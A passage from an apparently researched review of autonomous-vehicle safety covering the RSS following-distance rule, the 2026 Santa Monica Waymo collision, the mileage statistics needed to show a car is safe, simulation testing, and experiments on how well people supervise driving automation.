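The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it is still responding. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. The results are:

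- With a 0.5-second response: 15 + 0.25 + 80.08 − 56.25 = about 39 metres
- With a 1.5-second response: 45 + 2.25 + 90.75 − 56.25 = about 82 metres

One extra second of response time therefore adds 43 metres. Thirty of those metres are the distance the car covers in that second at 30 m/s, and most of the rest is extra braking distance, because the car has had longer to accelerate. If a driver who needs 1.5 seconds follows at the 39-metre gap, the worst case ends in a collision at a closing speed of about 18 m/s (41 mph).

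Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a rear car that follows the rule will never hit the car in front, if the assumptions hold. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The gap always becomes too small before a collision can happen, and braking in time then prevents the collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distance with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. Some developers use RSS in a run-time monitor, a simpler component that can override the main driving software.

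### Where the formula is too weak or too cautious

The proof covers only cars that behave within the chosen limits. The front car must not brake harder than a₃ or roll backwards. The rear car must brake at a₂ or harder, and its sensors must measure speeds and distances correctly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when these conditions fail. They found substantial problems, even though Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed one of them.

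Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that the rear car has weaker brakes than the front car when they derived their formula for a safe following distance. In that case, the gap is smallest at the start or after both cars have stopped. But a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car midway through braking, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. For example, suppose a car at 30 m/s is catching up with a lorry at 20 m/s. The car takes half a second to respond, without accelerating, and can then brake at 8 m/s², while the lorry can brake at only 3 m/s². The formula requires a gap of about 5 metres, but the car needs about 19 to avoid hitting the lorry. Koopman and colleagues added a condition to cover such cases.

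The other problems are harder to fix because they concern the values engineers put into the formula. Brakes fade when they overheat. One car may be on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice. Another car may cut in too close, or the car in front may swerve and reveal a stationary one. A run of bad sensor readings can also make the calculated gap wrong, and a fast vehicle may not have time to take enough readings to make this unlikely enough.

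*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a less obvious danger. If a learned model underestimates the front car's grip on the road, the front car is predicted to stop more slowly than it can, and the car behind leaves too little room. In the worked example, estimating the front car's braking at 6 m/s² instead of 8 would cut the calculated safe gap from 39 metres to 20.

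Choosing pessimistic values solves this but makes the car hard to use. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, its gap in the example would grow from 39 metres to 95. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response. A fairly ordinary pair of cars on a good road needed about 40 metres. If the rear car might be on ice while the front car had excellent grip, the gap grew to 727 metres, which other drivers would soon fill.

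They proposed dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or possible ice, and using the formula with suitable limits in each. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes safety depend on the vehicle identifying the conditions correctly. If it fails to detect a patch of ice, it could still keep only the gap meant for a dry road.

RSS also lets a car assume that a pedestrian it cannot see will not suddenly run out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car cannot prepare for every possible person behind every parked vehicle. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as hiding a child would cause gridlock, but they want the vehicle to slow down when the context makes a child more likely, for example when a ball rolls into the street.

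### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was traveling at 17 mph on a clear, dry morning. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

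Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB did not give an impact speed or a probable cause.

Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also claims that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, an average adult's risk of serious injury would be about 3% at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph. But they left out children under 16, whose height changes where a vehicle strikes them, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the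 benefit of the lower speed.

If both drivers braked at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean that Waymo's car started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the modelled human, which is a plausible advantage for a machine. However, the comparison depends on the human arriving at the same speed. The company's post does not name the model, but Waymo's established one, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are already on the hazard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system, distinguishes avoiding a dangerous situation from responding well once in it. NIEON tests only the response. According to the study, the model starts from the situation that the automated car's earlier driving produced, so it cannot show whether a person would have slowed down earlier.

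The main objection to Waymo's claim was that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off and avoided a panic stop, or taken another route. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) attributes this view to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, a critic of RSS. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US government, wanted Waymo to release its video.

The arithmetic supports Koopman's point about speed. On Waymo's figures, the car needed only about another half metre to stop in time. With the same reaction time, it would have stopped in time from about 16 mph. Even the human driver in Waymo's model, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, which might have given the girl time to get clear, since she came from its left and had already crossed most of its width. A small reduction in speed could therefore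 have had as much effect as superhuman reactions. This doesn't prove that an ordinary driver would have gone more slowly, and many parents on a school run probably wouldn't have.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced ReD, a newer reference model developed with TU Delft, which Waymo describes as a careful, competent driver. Like the earlier model, ReD is presented by Waymo as a benchmark for avoiding crashes, so a good score would not settle whether the car should have approached more slowly.

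### Where a machine can safely stop

After the collision, the Waymo stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane until a remote assistant directed it to the kerb. Stopping is a useful fallback at city speeds because it takes about a second and the traffic behind is slow enough to stop too. It also gives a person time to help. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers could begin with vehicles limited to 20 km/h in many conditions, since these can stop very quickly and are much less likely to kill a pedestrian. But a car that stops on a tram line or across the entrance to a fire station creates a new danger.

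A car stopped on a motorway is an obstacle. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 104 metres to stop, and may not see the car until the vehicle in front swerves around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who use this situation as an example, calculate that a car at 30 m/s needs 45 metres to stop even with very strong brakes and no reaction delay, and note that motorway drivers commonly leave smaller gaps. An automated car with a fault should therefore try to reach the shoulder or an exit, so it must be able to keep driving competently despite the fault. If it has driven into a closed construction area, as Waymo's cars did in Burlingame, it may have workers ahead and fast traffic alongside.

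The options for other machines depend as much on their surroundings as on their brakes.

| Machine | Safe state | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| City car at 17 mph | Stopped in the street | About one second of hard braking |
| Motorway car at 65 mph | Stopped on the shoulder or past an exit | About four seconds to stop in its lane, but longer to leave the traffic |
| Mine haul truck | Stopped on the haul road | Working brakes and an operator who can halt other vehicles |
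| Train at 200 km/h | Stopped on the track | About 1.5 km at 1 m/s², with signals holding other trains back |
| Small multi-rotor drone | Hovering, then landed | Working motors, enough battery and clear ground below |
| Aeroplane | Landed, ideally on a runway | Continuous control for minutes or hours |

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight because its wings need forward speed to hold it up. An airliner that loses its engines at cruising height can usually glide for over 100 kilometres, so its crew may have much more time to respond than a driver would. But someone or something has to fly it throughout the glide, so it needs backup controls that keep working after a failure.

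## How much safe operation it takes to prove safety

A car's stopping distance shows whether it can avoid a particular hazard, but not how often it will meet one it can't handle. That frequency is hard to learn from test driving because serious failures are rare even when people drive. At the 2025 US death rate, human drivers have about a 90% chance of covering ten million miles without a death. A fleet five times as deadly would still have a 58% chance of doing the same.

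### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of F with 95% confidence, the developer must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

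The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, when F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as human drivers get safer. At the rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, it is 294 million miles.

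A confidence level of 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being as safe as a person. The test also fails many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

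A clean record gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, the developer has to observe some deaths. If there are x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the requirements for injuries and crashes:

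| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than people is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

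They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimates that Waymo's cars drove about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, a fleet would need a little over two years to drive 275 million miles and about 70 years to drive 8.8 billion. Even the shorter test is possible only because the cars already carry passengers, so the evidence arrives after regulators have allowed them on the road.

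### After a death

A death does not make the test impossible to pass, but it makes the test longer. Let m be the number of deaths that a fleet with the human death rate would be expected to cause over the whole distance. The probability that it causes no more than one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74. For no more than two deaths, m must be 6.30. Dividing by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives the distance:

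| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

These distances are valid only if the developer fixes the length of the test in advance. Suppose a company plans to stop at 275 million miles, has one death, and extends the test to 435 million. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The formula also assumes that deaths are independent events, so a crash that kills three people should count as one event, and the company should compare its record with the human rate of fatal crashes.

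### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers had the same problem with aircraft decades earlier. Some critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of operation without a failure to demonstrate this, which would take a single machine about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies of a system that met this target at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

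Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

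They also rejected having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output most of them agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some inputs are difficult for every version. Different kinds of sensor on a car can also fail together, as when heavy spray blinds both a camera and a lidar.

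Littlewood and Strigini reached similar conclusions with a different argument. Under their model of ignorance, an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A billion failure-free hours would therefore justify just a 50% chance of a billion more. They also point out that testing reveals the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running would show that it hadn't.

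They advised against designs that need such reliability from software. UK nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well.

Human driving is a much easier standard to test against. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 0.27 deaths per million hours, or roughly 270 times the rate allowed for the aircraft equipment. A large fleet can therefore gather enough evidence about road deaths within a few years, but no test programme could do so for a new flight computer.

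### What the simple calculation leaves out

The zero-failure bound depends on an unchanging failure rate and independent miles. Commercial fleets have neither.

Developers change the software often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a reliability claim needs testing on the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles a month and gets new software every month. Even with no deaths, the record for any one version rules out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The developer can argue that most of the software is unchanged, but that is an engineering claim the mileage cannot confirm. A retrained network may behave differently in situations where nobody meant to change its behavior.

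A safety record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. If 1% of a fleet's 275 million miles were on motorways, a record of no deaths there would rule out only rates above 109 deaths per 100 million motorway miles. Driving on city streets is poor evidence of motorway safety, because an error that causes a bruise at 17 mph can kill at 65 mph.

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas every car in a fleet may run the same software and make the same mistake, as the three Waymo cars did when they drove into the closed section of Highway 101. Adding cars to a fleet therefore increases its miles faster than it increases the evidence that the fleet is safe. Suppose a city has a 1% chance each day of a power cut that switches off its traffic lights. A fleet there has a 37% chance of operating for 100 days without encountering one, whether it has ten cars or ten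 thousand.

Finally, the danger may be spread over many rare situations. If 1,000 kinds of situation each kill someone once in 100 billion miles, together they cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers. The developer may never have seen most of them, and fixing one would lower the death rate by only 0.1%.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

The zero-failure bound does not account for what a developer knows before the first mile, such as the results of design reviews and tests of the emergency stopping system. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The developer assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, which together form a prior, and updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior in detail, and with few or no failures the choice of prior largely determines the result.

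Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The developer states only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. For example, a developer might be 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method would assign the remaining 10% to the car being only just worse than human drivers, because a clean record from such a car is the hardest to distinguish from a safe car's record.

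If the developer starts with 90% confidence that the car is safe enough, the odds are 9:1, and 95% confidence requires 19:1. Driving without a death has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the developer starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The method is sound, but it reduces the test driving needed only because of the prior. Being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already a stronger claim than the one the road test is meant to support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could justify this prior with a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. That would help only with failures the subsystem can detect. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of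 residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads.

The strong prior also greatly increases the effect of a death. A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the formula of Zhao and colleagues, compared with 435 million after one death in the simple calculation. The requirement rises so much because the least favourable prior now splits the probability between an almost perfect car and one that is slightly too dangerous, and a death nearly rules out the almost perfect car.

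### Carrying a record over to new conditions

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to new cities and new software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the developer then updates its software. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the developer is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

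The last figure is odd because the original version needed only 69 million miles in total. The difference arises because the developer was highly confident in the original version's safety but less confident that the update had not made it worse. The calculation still shows that a small doubt about an update can greatly increase the number of miles needed.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The goal is to show that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

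After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 scenarios raise confidence only as much as about 120 new summer scenarios would. Adding more winter scenarios has little further effect, because the assessor is still unsure whether the seasons are comparable. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the software stays the same; Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. A company moving from a sunny city to a snowy one could not use this argument, because it would have no reason to believe that the new conditions were at least as safe.

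Insurers need a similar calculation to set prices in new cities. Jang applied an insurance method called credibility weighting to 648 reported Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The method estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own rate and the average for all four. The weight on a city's own rate ranged from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix, so even tens of millions of miles in a city supplied less than half of its estimate. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles and the four-city average was 5.59, which puts Austin's estimate at about 6.1.

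Forecasts for cities without a record were far less certain. A more detailed model, which also accounts for how similar the cities' roads and traffic are, gave Miami a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold difference. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were 0.7 to 1.2, well below Phoenix's 2.9, the lowest rate among the four existing cities. These estimates are probably too low, likely because they leave out the effect of the main software version, which the model puts at about six times its baseline. Jang also tested several ways of measuring similarity between cities, and none was clearly best. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take data from about twelve cities to tell the measures apart reliably.

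### Less severe events

Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure their rates sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers. A low crash rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two rates rise and fall together.

Among human drivers, there was about one death for every 174 reported crashes in 2013. An automated car may have a different ratio. Its quick braking could prevent most minor collisions in slow traffic, while a perception fault could occasionally make it fail to detect a motorcyclist at high speed. If it had half as many crashes as human drivers, but each was twice as likely to kill, it would cause as many deaths. Injuries are a better guide than minor crashes because they are closer in severity to deaths, but a developer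 still has to show that the ratio of deaths to injuries holds at the speeds where the cars drive.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that accounts for unreported crashes and raises the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would look safer than human drivers only by the higher figure.

Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over from the software. The trend can help a company plan its testing. But disengagements may also fall because the cars are on easier routes or the test drivers trust them more, and too much trust makes the cars more dangerous.

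### Simulation

By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted the same as road miles, the total would already have exceeded the 8.8-billion-mile estimate.

Simulated miles don't count as much as real ones, because a simulator can reveal only the failures that it reproduces. The simulator for TU Delft's racing drone predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument and agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that judges each result can be trusted, and running more tests does not remove it. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that their simulator leaves out an important danger, a billion simulated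 miles without a failure should not make them more than about 90% confident that the car is safe.

### Dense testing and the Mcity study

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to concentrate on dangerous moments. Other cars in the simulation make risky manoeuvres much more often than real drivers do, and testers correct for this by giving the resulting crashes less weight. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic but once in 100 miles of the test, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic, provided that the model of that traffic is right.

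Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The simulation covered urban driving in daylight and dry weather, with a 30 mph speed limit.

Researchers first gave Autoware, a self-driving software system, something like a driving test. It covered 14 competencies, such as turning left across traffic, with 33 to 99 cases for each, and a single collision meant failing that competency. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including following another car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing and obeying traffic lights. It collided in under 3% of unprotected left turns and in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. Both count as failures, although they are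 very different problems. More fundamentally, RAND argued in testimony that a licence-style test can show that a car has basic driving skills but cannot assess its safety performance.

Liu and colleagues then had the software drive about 3,500 laps in traffic, using importance sampling. They estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, compared with 0.000003 per mile for human drivers in Michigan. To check the traffic model, they also simulated human drivers and got 0.00000293 crashes per mile, close to the real rate.

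The laps also exposed faults that the testers had not been looking for. At one roundabout, Autoware planned a way around a car that had edged slightly into its path, then got stuck. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a tester working from a list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

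The study is good evidence that dense testing finds hidden faults, but weaker evidence that it can prove a good car safe. A car that crashes every 330 miles on average has a 95% chance of crashing within 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving, so testers hardly needed importance sampling to find that this one was dangerous. They also gave the software the true positions of everything around it, which left out perception errors. Making other drivers more aggressive does not make unfamiliar objects or misleading road markings more common, so a car that fails because of those could still do well on the test.

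The crash rate doesn't measure the safety of commercial fleets. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can easily get it, and they acknowledge that it may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. They also ran a small trial on the real track with a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, at about 20 mph. It passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Even if the ten cases were a random sample of such encounters, they would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

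## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The safety of a supervised car depends on how often the software makes a dangerous error and how often the supervisor fails to prevent the harm. Road mileage measures only the combined result. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people supervise machines, first with radar operators and later with drivers, and most of their results are unfavorable to driver assistance.

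### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator than a simpler one does. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, usually in abnormal conditions and after a long time without practice.

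Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and may not know whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. A driver who has let a car steer itself for months could have the same difficulty if the system stops working on a wet bend.

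Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. A driver builds up similar knowledge, such as that a motorcycle has been in the blind spot for the last minute, but someone who has just looked up from a phone doesn't have it.

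Supervising the machine is also difficult. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a car might steer against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel would feel nothing until the car could no longer hold its lane.

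Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly things go wrong. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what has happened and shut it down themselves. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. If it fails at an intermediate speed, people can rely on responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. A car's errors at motorway speed often leave only a few seconds to act, so many of these errors need an automatic response too.

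Bainbridge's paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. Drivers have one advantage over plant operators, since they have practised braking for obstacles for years, but that advantage may not last. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, with skills that their successors would lack. People who learn to drive in cars that mostly drive themselves could likewise lack the skills of earlier drivers.

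### The limits of attention

Bainbridge also wrote that nobody, however motivated, can keep an effective watch for longer than about 30 minutes on a display that hardly ever changes. This finding came from the Second World War. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, describes how British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more and more blips as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

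Shalev summarises the main experiment in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in every 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. They missed far more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. Participants who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely.

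Mackworth also tried to motivate people. Telling them to expect more skips during a supposed danger period made no difference, but a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder sharply improved their performance. A well-timed reminder may therefore be more useful than an instruction at the start of a long watch.

The pointer skipped once every 100 seconds on average. A driver whose car makes one dangerous error in 100 hours waits 3,600 times as long. But a road is more interesting than a blank dial, and a car drifting towards a barrier is much easier to notice than a skipped step. The half-hour limit therefore doesn't transfer directly to driving. Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" also goes further than the experiment, in which people missed more skips but not all of them.

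Evidence from driving supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier 40-minute simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall performance was not significantly worse when supervising a Level 2 system than when driving by hand. But performance fell more steeply under automation as the drive went on, and drivers became more likely to report hazards that weren't there.

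### Not looking

People supervising automation can miss an error because they are looking at something else. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) states that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked at a tablet more often and checked their speed less often during automated driving than when they drove themselves.

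People also do other things while supervising automation in their everyday driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 whose Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed on motorways. They drove in three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the research. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than with it off. The last group, made up of frequent motorway drivers using the newest software, was distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on. If system errors are equally likely at any moment, about three in ten would begin while such a driver was distracted, although a brief distraction wouldn't always prevent a response.

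The second study tested whether reminders help. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered a total of about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and about half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

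Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate at which those warnings escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the warnings and how to silence them by nudging the wheel. Around the time of a warning, they also looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure, since individual lapses became shorter but more frequent. The sample is also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 Autopilot lockouts. Still, the study is good evidence that drivers learn to satisfy whatever a monitoring system measures.

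An eye-tracking camera is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, a car needs a robust way of detecting wandering attention to earn a good rating for its partial automation safeguards. But a camera can only show where the driver is looking, not whether they are paying attention.

### Looking without understanding

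In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from Volvo Cars, ran three experiments with 106 drivers in real cars on a test track. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene to avoid hitting it.

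Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 28% of drivers (21 of 76) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to expectation. The drivers saw the obstacle but didn't realise they had to act, probably because the system had handled everything else for half an hour.

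With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who crash runs from about 19% to 39%. The share could well be lower on a public road, because people on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them come to harm, and a driver might reasonably decide that a garbage bag isn't worth an emergency stop. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentage, though. If even 5% of attentive drivers failed this way, drivers would still fail to prevent one error in twenty with a camera keeping everyone's eyes on the road.

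Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control. One way to share control is to let drivers adjust the steering without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose cars allow this are 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Drivers may not do what they say in a survey, and those who like to steer may have chosen such cars.

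Shared steering can also cause confusion. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people drive a simulator with two kinds of partly automated steering. One kind steered along with the driver through forces on the wheel, and the other gave way whenever the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Many drivers disliked having to overcome the car's resistance, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

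### Understanding too late

A driver may notice and understand an error but run out of time. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to monitor an automated car or to read a newspaper, and to take control when the car prompted them. There was no emergency. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the fastest driver took control after about 60 metres and the slowest after about 800. Reading the newspaper made drivers slower and their times more variable.

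The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the slowest times don't prove that anyone needed 25 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton were interested in ordinary handovers, such as leaving a motorway, and warned designers not to base the warning time on the average driver. They thought even seven seconds' notice could be too short for a routine handover and could make people swerve or brake harshly.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the conditions varied widely. The table shows some of the differences between pairs of conditions in the same study.

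| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
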